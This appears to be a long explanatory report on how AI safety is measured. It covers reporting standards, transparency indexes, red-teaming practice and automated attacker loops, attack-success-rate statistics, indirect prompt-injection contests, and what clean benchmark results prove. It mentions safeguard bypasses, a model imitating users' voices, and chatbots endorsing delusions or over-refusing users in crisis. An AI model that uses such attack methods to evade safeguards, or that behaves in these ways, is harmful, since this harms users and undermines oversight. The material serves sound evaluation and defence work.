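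These details matter even when the benchmark is well known. McCaslin and colleagues mention that for its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a published biology benchmark but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change is reasonable, but someone who knows only the published version would misread the score.

STREAM also covers elicitation, which is the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model. The company should report the exact version it tested, the safeguards that were switched on, and the techniques the testers used. If the safeguards made the model refuse 60 of the 200 questions, a score of 61% would mean that it answered 122 of the 140 questions it attempted correctly, or 87%. Someone who got past the safeguards would have a much more capable model than the card suggests.

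For the result itself, the company gives a typical score and the best one, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of times it ran the test. It also reports what happened under other conditions, for example without internet access. Then it compares the model with people. It describes who they were, how it recruited them, how they scored, how it encouraged them to do well, and how their test differed from the model's. If trained virologists got 40% on the same questions, 61% would no longer look reassuring. (A company that has no human comparison explains why and offers another one.)

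The last five items cover what the company concluded. To meet them, a company connects its overall judgement of the risk to the test results, says what evidence would have proved that judgement wrong and whether it wrote this down beforehand, and predicts how models will perform in the near future. It also discloses how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. Companies seldom have an incentive to volunteer those last two facts, but a reader would trust a result less after learning that staff had only one afternoon to interpret it.

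McCaslin and colleagues think many of the same items suit other fields, including cybersecurity, so it is fair to apply them to the hacking test of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's account covers the basics well, giving the number of challenges, the number of attempts, the rule for counting a success, and a conclusion tied to its thresholds. But a reader can't tell from "11 of 12" whether the model solved a given challenge once in 75 attempts or every time, which is why STREAM calls for a typical result as well as the best one.

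The exact version matters too, because Google DeepMind ran some of its internal tests on a similar earlier model. The newer model also had better tools and more steps than Gemini 2.5, so a comparison needs results for Gemini 2.5 with the same tools and number of steps. The text safety line in the shorter model card, −10.4%, is much less informative because it omits the score.

When these details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave them out of the report, show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. This is better than asking readers to accept the omission on trust.

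STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could satisfy every item by fully describing a test made up of useless questions. Audit Cards, another 2025 proposal that McCaslin and colleagues discuss, would record more about the circumstances of a test, such as the evaluators' computing resources and data and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. The two would complement each other, because a reader who knows how a test worked may still not know whether the testers had enough time or access to do it properly.

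### How far the scorers agree

If two people score the same document differently, the scores depend on the scorers as well as the company. Wan and colleagues checked for this by having two researchers independently score all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. The researchers agreed on 89.4%, compared with about 85% in the earlier editions, and the other 138 were settled by discussion.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The average score was about 31 before companies replied, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. The scorers' actual agreement was about three quarters of the way from 57% to 100%. That is good for this kind of work, although the scorers were on the same team and could have made the same mistakes.

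The safety index is harder to check. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, lets each reviewer decide how to weight the indicators, and doesn't have every reviewer grade every domain. An average of C could come from seven reviewers who all gave the company a C or from a panel split between B and D.

Small differences can also decide a grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when a C+ is worth 2.3. One reviewer giving it a B instead of a C in a single domain would probably have been enough to restore the C+. (In fact, the institute's discussion of the results still calls it a C+, while its table and Axios give a C.)

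The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that their scoring also involves subjective judgement, but they publish a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores. A reader who thinks Anthropic deserved more than 34% can find the criterion they would score differently and challenge the quotation or reasoning behind the score. This is arguably more useful than a high rate of agreement between scorers whose reasons aren't published.

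Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others. The Future of Life Institute then used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the scoring. Anthropic came first in both studies, but the two results aren't fully independent. Its safety framework got 34% from Stelling and colleagues and a B- from the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had revised the framework in between, but the reviewers thought the revision weakened it, so improvements to the framework are unlikely to explain the difference. The companies' rankings are therefore more informative than their scores.

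### Rewards for publishing

Companies can raise some scores without changing how they test or train their models. In the transparency index, each company saw its provisional score and could respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. This is a success for a transparency index, because more information became public, but a company's extra points don't show that its models became safer. Only 15 of the 100 indicators belong to the index's groups on risks and the measures against them, and a company can also earn points for disclosing its water use, its organisation chart and the cost of its model.

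Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part. One said it doesn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy to prepare a report. A third argued that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that mainly serve other businesses. That argument is hard to reconcile with the results, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all mainly serve other businesses. Lack of time is a more plausible reason. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a small staff or a decision to give paperwork low priority.

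The safety index also gives credit for some paperwork, including signing voluntary codes, answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey and submitting answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire. The OECD published a synthesis of the Hiroshima answers in September 2025, which the institute describes as one of the first comparative views of how companies manage risk. But Google's answers mostly repeated a report it had already published, so submitting the questionnaire may add little to what the public knows. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That is a political position, which a company with excellent safety tests might reasonably refuse to take.

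The institute also uses evidence from outside the companies, such as scores on third-party safety benchmarks and reports of serious incidents. xAI got an F in the current harms domain after reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. This part of the index can show when a company with good published policies has released a harmful product. Even so, one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", partly because many harms are hard to count or to trace to one company.

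### Absent or only undisclosed

A zero on a checklist can mean that a company didn't do something or that it did it without disclosing it. The Future of Life Institute says it often can't tell which. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind had each either described their policy in the survey or published something close to one, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. A scorer using only public documents could have concluded that these two had no policy.

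The institute overstates the evidence when it writes that no company conducts human uplift trials on its flagship model. These trials measure how much AI helps people do something dangerous. The evidence shows only that no company has disclosed such a trial. The institute may well be right, since a company would have good reason to publish a reassuring result from an expensive trial, but a company with an alarming result would have a reason to withhold it.

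Even a finding that a company has not published something is uncertain, because searchers can miss relevant documents. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents themselves and also had an AI agent search them. The agent found additional relevant information on about 13 of the 100 indicators per company, while the human team found more than the agent on about eight. Not all of this would have changed a score, and people still had to discard irrelevant results. The team were specialists who spent weeks searching, so a scorer with less time would probably miss more. Letting companies see and correct their scores can fix such omissions, but only for companies that reply.

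The opposite error, crediting a company for red teaming it did badly or not at all, is harder to fix. A checklist can't distinguish a company that ran a careful exercise from one that only wrote a convincing account of it. Stelling and colleagues list this gap between documents and practice among the limitations of their study, and the Future of Life Institute says that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Checking whether the exercise took place, and whether it was any good, requires looking at the exercise itself.

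## Red teaming: what exercises find and what their results mean

Companies rarely publish a red-team exercise in full, but OpenAI and Microsoft have each explained how they run them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's work with outside testers, which goes back to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Microsoft's paper on red teaming 100 products draws on more than 80 exercises by the company's own team.

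### An exercise from start to finish

An exercise begins with choosing what to look for. At OpenAI, internal teams usually choose first, because they have seen the early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger. Ideally they write down each risk, who might suffer from it, and who or what would cause it. Outside testers can then narrow or widen this list. OpenAI prioritised areas such as natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

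Microsoft's team (Bullwinkel and colleagues) starts from the harm a product could do and works backwards to how it might happen. Besides attackers, its testers play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The team thinks such a failure is probably worse than a deliberate attack that produces the same output. In some exercises, testers posed as people who had lost a loved one or wanted to harm themselves, much like the frightened user in the story of the imagined chatbot.

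The threat a company chooses to test for largely determines whom it recruits. OpenAI considers testers' profession, languages, location, age and gender. It has also brought in scientists to judge whether a model's laboratory protocols would work.

The company then decides which version of the model the testers will see. An early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but it is harder to use and may understate the abilities of the finished product. A nearly finished version with safeguards is closer to what the public will get, although it may lack the monitoring that catches abusive accounts. Only the released product has all the safeguards and monitoring, and by then people are already using it. This choice affects what a result means. If testers attack the chatbot with its filter on and get nothing harmful, they don't know whether the model produced nothing harmful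 or the filter blocked what it produced.

Testers may use the product, write programs that send it prompts, or work on a platform that displays several responses side by side. Some get a list of risks to test, and others explore as they like. OpenAI usually asks them to record each prompt and response, the type of harm, how serious it is, and how they decided.

Somebody must then judge which recorded responses are failures. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a key challenge, since testers often find behaviour that no existing policy covers. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, then built safeguards and a test that detects when it uses any other voice.

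Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the teams that build the products fix them. For its Phi-3 models, Microsoft ran several rounds of attack and repair. Retests like these need new attacks as well as the old ones, because a fix can introduce new problems. OpenAI also turns findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' prompts, and a GPT-4 grader checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they are a benchmark rather than red teaming.

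Practice has changed somewhat since these papers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves "red teaming" for stress-testing particular safeguards and treats experts' assessments of what a model can do as a separate activity. The 2024 paper counted scientists' assessments of the o1 models as red teaming. OpenAI's newer system cards could therefore appear to report less red teaming than older ones when only the label has changed. OpenAI also says that outside groups tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks both with and without safeguards, which makes it easier to tell what the safeguards contribute.

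Other companies may be less orderly. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), practitioners said that red teaming often happens just before release, after the product is finished, and that they rarely involve users. A team that finds a serious failure in the last week before release can adjust a filter but probably doesn't have time to retrain the model.

### Letting a model do the attacking

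Automated red teaming is a loop. For example, a company might give an attacking model the goal of making the chatbot endorse a delusion. The attacking model writes 200 opening messages, the chatbot replies, and a grader scores the replies. The attacking model then gets the 15 messages whose replies came closest to the goal and writes variations on them. The loop continues until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.

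Much of the research already depends on automation. Feffer and Sinha sorted 104 papers by method and found that 42 used AI to help people write test cases or find errors, and another 14 used a search that alters a prompt until the model fails. Only 20 relied on people working by hand. The rest attacked a particular part of a model or its training. Google runs a similar automated loop on its Chrome agent, in which language models expand on attacks that security researchers wrote.

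The main advantage of automated red teaming is the number of tests it can run. Microsoft's team had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built a toolkit that writes prompts, runs attacks and scores the results. A program can also send the same prompt hundreds of times, or rerun all the prompts whenever the model changes. According to Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly*, constant automated attacks have helped "significantly increase" Gemini's protection against indirect prompt injection, but the company gives no rate from before or after.

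The disadvantage is that the loop optimises only for what its grader rewards. If the grader rewards replies that confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, the attacking model will learn nothing from a reply in which the chatbot warmly asks what the neighbours did next, though a psychiatrist might find that reply more dangerous. Feffer and Sinha point out that graders trained on existing collections of offensive dialogue detect only certain kinds of offence. In Microsoft's experience, model graders work well for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where its team has asked specialists instead.

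People are therefore still needed to decide what counts as harm and to notice new kinds of it. A program can then look for more examples. But the practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* reported limited use and widespread distrust of the automated tools they had.

### One model, four attack success rates

Testers who count their successes usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading. The rate is usually the share of forbidden requests that an attacker got the model to answer at least once, and the attacker may have had one try at each request or several hundred.

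Suppose the imagined company tests its chatbot on 100 forbidden requests, and the chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives one. With one try per request, the attack success rate should be about 2%. With 50 tries per request, where one harmful answer is enough to count as a success, the rate should be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Those figures assume a perfect grader. A more realistic one might flag 90% of the harmful answers but also 5% of the harmless ones. With one try, the reported success rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or about 7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes would be false alarms. Over 50 tries the false alarms accumulate, and if they are independent, the reported rate reaches 97%.

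| | Perfect grader | Realistic grader |
|---|---|---|
| One try per request | 2% | 7% |
| 50 tries per request | 64% | 97% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these four numbers about the same chatbot. One try is arguably closer to what an ordinary user does, and 50 tries is closer to what a determined attacker does, so both results are useful if the company says which it is reporting.

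Readers also can't convert a one-try rate into a many-try rate. A second chatbot might never answer 60 of the requests and have a 5% chance of answering each of the other 40 on each try. Its average over one try is also 2%, but its rate after 50 tries is only 37%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in tests of Meta's Llama 2 models. Some settings left the one-try rate near 20% but spread the risk over more requests, so the many-try rate rose sharply.

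Chouldechova and colleagues also found a published study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on Llama 2. The method that scored 89% had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the other had one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to a Llama 2 model, without any special technique, 83% succeeded within 50 tries. The best technique in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but the technique may have added little beyond what repeated tries achieve.

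An attack success rate can depend on which attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest on attacking AI agents in which 464 participants held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging. Of those attacks, 8,648 succeeded, which is 13% of the submissions but 3% of the chats. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so the 13% figure partly measures how well they recognised a success.

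### When two systems can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Comparing the success rates of two attacks when one gets 392 tries and the other gets one fails this condition. It is the same mistake as calling a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. To avoid it, testers need to define what counts as a success, what range of requests the test represents, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

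The other condition is measurement validity: the published rates must measure those quantities. They may not if the requests aren't harmful. A study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The study reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in that category and thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be fine. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe, even though only one answer clearly broke the policy.

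The grader can also distort a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate for both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each system succeed and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. On one system, the grader catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the grader makes different mistakes on it.

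Researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed that their graders often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. The same could easily happen when a company compares a new model with its predecessor, because safety tuning changes how a model phrases its refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each system and correcting the rates if the errors differ much. They found that studies rarely report these errors.

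### Who tests and who grades

Red teaming exercises vary widely in who takes part and in how many people do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by type of tester (professional red-teamers, specialists in other fields, paid crowdworkers or members of the public) and by size, from fewer than 100 people to more than 1,000. These differences could affect what a team finds.

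Most of the evidence on how testers' expertise affects red teaming results comes from comparing exercises that also differed in other ways. In the cases that Feffer and Sinha examined, crowdworkers and members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two companies described six or seven months of testing before release. People with little time kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce, and may have left harder ones untested. Specialists chose different risks and explored them in more depth. But they also had more time and sometimes had access to model versions without safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to their knowledge.

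*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of attackers' backgrounds more directly. In an exercise at Google DeepMind, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Each attacker got computer-generated instructions that specified which rule to make the model break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for members of the targeted group to make half of these attacks.

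Two graders then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Many of the 286 graders had also been attackers, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. Most conversations about a group went to graders from that group, but the researchers also collected ratings from people outside it for comparison.

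The attackers' background made no significant difference to how often they succeeded, but the graders' background affected the results. Graders from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For other graders, Weidinger and colleagues give 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The table's figure is more plausible, because the same table gives 41% for each of the two rules, on hate speech and on stereotypes (though the combined figure should then also be 41%). The difference between the two groups of graders was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but for stereotypes it was 44% against 41%, which could be chance. Graders from the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes.

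A company that recruits a varied group of attackers but has similar people grade all the results may therefore miss much of the benefit. Graders often disagreed even with careful instructions. Their overall agreement was 0.50 on a measure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disputes were about the rules themselves, such as whether a hateful character in a story counts as hate speech. An attack success rate for this sort of harm depends heavily on who grades the attacks.

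Instructions seem to affect which subjects testers cover. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from four sources into 20 topics: their own testers, an exercise by Anthropic, a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations in which users had flagged a bad response. Their own testers concentrated on racial and gender bias and on medicine, as instructed. Testers in the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises had much looser instructions, but their conversations were no more evenly spread, clustering around subjects such as help with malicious acts, passwords and personal data. The exercises also differed in their models and participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, but it suggests that freedom to explore won't by itself produce broad coverage.

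Most worryingly, the three red-team exercises barely covered the topics that users flagged most often in real conversations. Two topics, one on advice and recommendations and the other on image analysis and software, made up 44% of the flagged conversations but under 1% of those from the exercises. However, users may have flagged answers that were merely useless, and the STAR testers, unlike users, couldn't upload files.

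### Discovery or security theatre

Feffer and Sinha base their charge of "security theater" partly on six exercises that tested models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Specific examples of the behaviour were public in only three cases. The companies often said little about their fixes, so outsiders could seldom tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and Sinha worry that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company gets credit for doing the exercise regardless of what it finds. They also doubt that an internal team would recommend blocking its employer's product, while outside testers who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it.

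The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence against red teaming than it sounds. If a team finds a failure and the company fixes it before launch, red teaming has worked. For example, after testers found a type of prompt that got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images, OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Feffer and Sinha themselves say that in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their complaint about undisclosed fixes is stronger, because without that information outsiders can't tell whether a company acted on the findings.

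Practitioners reply that red teaming was meant to discover problems, never to certify a model as safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete", and that the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their conditions to exercises that only look for examples of bad behaviour, since one example is enough to prove that a failure exists. Ahmad and colleagues agree with the critics that red teaming is not a panacea, and add that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding companies accountable for the findings.

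This argument supports red teaming but does little to justify the way companies sometimes cite it. Ahmad and colleagues also list public trust among the benefits of red teaming, but if an exercise can show only that failures exist, the fact that it took place is no reason to trust the model more.

A count such as Google's 350 exercises in a year bears only on whether the company carried out the step, and it is weak evidence even for that, because nobody outside can check it. A few more facts would make it far more informative:

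- the version of the model the testers attacked, and which safeguards were on
- who the testers were, how long they had and what they were told to look for
- how many separate failures they found at each level of severity, and who graded them
- how many failures the company fixed, and how many came back when it retested
- which serious risks nobody tested

For the imagined chatbot, these facts would fit into a short paragraph: twelve testers, three of them psychiatrists, spent 400 hours testing the release version with its filter on. They found 31 failures, four of them severe. The company fixed 28, including all the severe ones, but two of those 28 came back in the retest. Nobody tested conversations in languages other than English.

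## Safety benchmarks and what a clean result shows

A red team can find a failure, but a company needs a benchmark to say how often it happens, or to say that several hundred prompts produced none. Companies rely heavily on these scores. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests. The strength of that claim depends on how the tests were built.

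### How AILuminate turns prompts into a grade

Google reported strong results for one of its Gemma models on the AILuminate benchmark. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, designed the benchmark to work for any general chatbot. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products.

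Building a safety benchmark starts with a list of hazards. AILuminate has 12 categories, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and specialist advice such as medical advice. Each category needs a rule for which answers are acceptable, because an answer about suicide could contain a method or a helpline number. Writers then produce prompts that might lead a model to break the rule. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, by May 2026 the AILuminate tests contained 59,624 prompts and 477 images, and the consortium had tested 109 models.

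The consortium keeps the prompts of the official test secret and gives developers a separate set for practice. If the official prompts were public, a developer could train a model to refuse those specific prompts, perhaps without meaning to. Secrecy reduces this risk but may not remove it, since a company that runs its model on its own servers could in principle log the prompts it receives.

Next, the testers send each prompt to the system and record the answer. Several AI models then grade the answers, and AILuminate combines their grades. If one grader misses a certain kind of harm, the others may catch it. Combining grades helps much less when all the graders miss the same kind, which could easily happen with models trained on similar data.

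The benchmark converts the share of answers that break its rules into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. An Excellent requires a rate below 0.1%, and the other grades depend on how the system compares with reference models. A system graded Good broke the rules between half and one and a half times as often as the reference. If the reference failed on 4% of prompts, a Good system failed on 2% to 6%. A buyer can use the grades to compare two chatbots, but not to judge whether either is safe enough.

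AILuminate's safety test exists in English, French and Chinese. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* also announced a Hindi version for early 2025, but Hindi wasn't among the languages that MLCommons listed in May 2026. A newer branch of AILuminate tests whether models stay safe under jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. This branch is less mature, and the results in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* are for version 0.5.

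In the French results for version 1.0, MLCommons graded two small models Good, Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini. It tested both without any outside filter, so the grades apply to the models alone and not to the products that companies build on them. Both models date from 2024, and their grades are no guide to the systems most people use now. Three other systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, qualified for the test but don't appear in the results, because their providers either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out. Nvidia belongs to the working group that built the benchmark. Because companies can opt out, the results probably make the field look somewhat safer than it is.

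### What zero failures rule out

Suppose the company behind the imagined chatbot tests it with 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, and the grader marks none of the answers as harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much such a result can prove. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but its main results rest on school-level probability that anyone can check.

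If a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of prompts like these, and the trials are independent, its chance of answering *n* prompts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would therefore have a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure.

The same formula gives the highest harm rate that is still plausible after a clean result. Setting the chance of a clean sheet to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%, which is about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.57%. (Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in one's head.)

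The company would need 2,995 prompts to bring the 59% below 5%. The table, with figures from Kaur, shows how often a faulty model would pass tests of different sizes.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

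The top row shows that a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence that a model fails less often than once in 100, because a model with that failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once. For the same failure rate, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven are at least that large. The eighth, XSTest, uses its 250 safe prompts to test whether models refuse too much, so it wouldn't detect harmful answers anyway. The lower rows don't show that safety benchmarks are worthless, and the paper argues against critics who come close to saying they are.

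The 59% is the chance that a model with this harm rate passes the test. To estimate the chance that a model that has passed has this harm rate, the company also needs a view of what was likely before the test. If the company thought the chatbot was equally likely to fail at a rate of 0.1% or 0.05%, seeing no failures on 520 prompts would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%, a change hardly worth reporting. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it from 50% to about 7%.

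How far a test needs to lower the probability that a model is unsafe depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. According to Kaur, that takes a clean result on 915 prompts if the failure rate that would worry the regulator is 1%, but on 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. For harms rarer than roughly one in 70,000, a clean result on that many prompts wouldn't even shift the odds by a factor of two.

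A larger benchmark is therefore the wrong thing to ask for when failures are catastrophic and very rare. Kaur recommends that companies say openly that a clean result can't certify a model as safe in such a category, and rely on other evidence. It's unknown whether help with biological weapons, for example, is this rare, because hardly anyone has measured how often models give it. The rate also depends on the scoring rule. A stricter rule counts borderline answers as failures, so failures are more common and a test of the same size is more likely to detect them.

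Kaur also finds that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong a piece of evidence as a single failure. The comparison is between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5%. The first would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the safer model, though less strongly than no failures would. When harms are rare, a single failure favours the less safe model and is stronger evidence than a clean result. Whatever a failure implies about the rate, the company should care about it if the answer is a working recipe for a nerve agent.

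Companies more often claim that a new model is safer than the last one, and supporting that claim takes a much larger benchmark. A company needs 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. A company could halve the harm rate and be unable to show it, or report an improvement that was due to luck.

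### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

All of these figures assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts usually aren't independent. Benchmark writers tend to start with a modest number of ideas and write several versions of each. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the next one safely too, so the second answer adds less information than the first.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* to get an effective sample size. *m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different families) to 1 (always the same). If the 520 prompts come in families of ten and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. The bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families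 of 25 and the same *ρ*, the effective sample size is about 153 and the bound is about 1.9%.

Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and that a company should use a model that includes the clustering directly. A clean result also contains no information about whether failures cluster, because every answer in the test was safe. The company has to estimate *ρ* from a model that did fail, or assume a cautious value.

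Repeated sampling causes a similar problem, which Kaur illustrates with the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported that in four cases it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. This share is arguably more useful than the share of prompts, because users receive single responses.

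The same reasoning applies to red teaming. A skilled attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has carried out one trial. Independent trials would require different attackers who each start from scratch and share no notes. If a company counted the messages as 100 independent trials, it would greatly exaggerate the significance of finding no failures.

A single trial of this kind can still provide strong evidence. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that an unsafe model produces once in 1,000 prompts. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones has the same success rate against unsafe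 models, but its failure lowers the odds by only a third. This is another reason why readers can learn little from an attack success rate alone.

Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and companies would have to measure their own. They can measure the first by running the campaign against a model they know is unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The second is harder to measure because somebody has to decide which models count as acceptable.

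### Choosing the right thing to count

A large, well-sampled benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the recommendations Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 give considerable weight to construct validity. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the behaviour that the developer wants to prevent.

The clearest example is the refusal rate, which is easy to measure and often stands in for safety. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but leave a suicidal person without support or a helpline number. Anthropic considers it a failure for a model to simply decline to engage with a user in crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold operational details that would enable harm, so a flat refusal is rarely the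 best answer there either.

The obvious remedy is to count both harm and excessive refusal as failures, as Anthropic asks researchers to do in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*. Artificial Analysis takes a similar approach in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which presents a new index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test to score how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A combined score is better than a refusal rate, but its two parts should also be reported separately. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 81% of harmless ones has the same simple average as one that scores 90% on both, and a hospital and a bank might reasonably prefer different models.

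A safety score can also reflect a model's general ability rather than its safety. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than what it is able to do. SafetyBench, one of the suites that Kaur examined, consists of multiple-choice questions. A model that knows more medicine will presumably choose the safe option about drug doses more often, even if it is just as willing to help a poisoner. Greater ability can also lower a safety score. A weak model may look safe on requests for malware because the code it writes doesn't work, and its successor may then seem more dangerous when only its programming has improved. Developers can check for these effects by comparing many models' safety scores with their scores on general tests. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the safety benchmark adds little information beyond the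 general tests.

Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can also change with the order of the answer options and with whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. A company that changes the format between two models can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

### Short prompts and long conversations

Like most benchmarks, version 1.0 of AILuminate tests models on single prompts rather than conversations. But in the example of the man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot went wrong only after about twenty messages. Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

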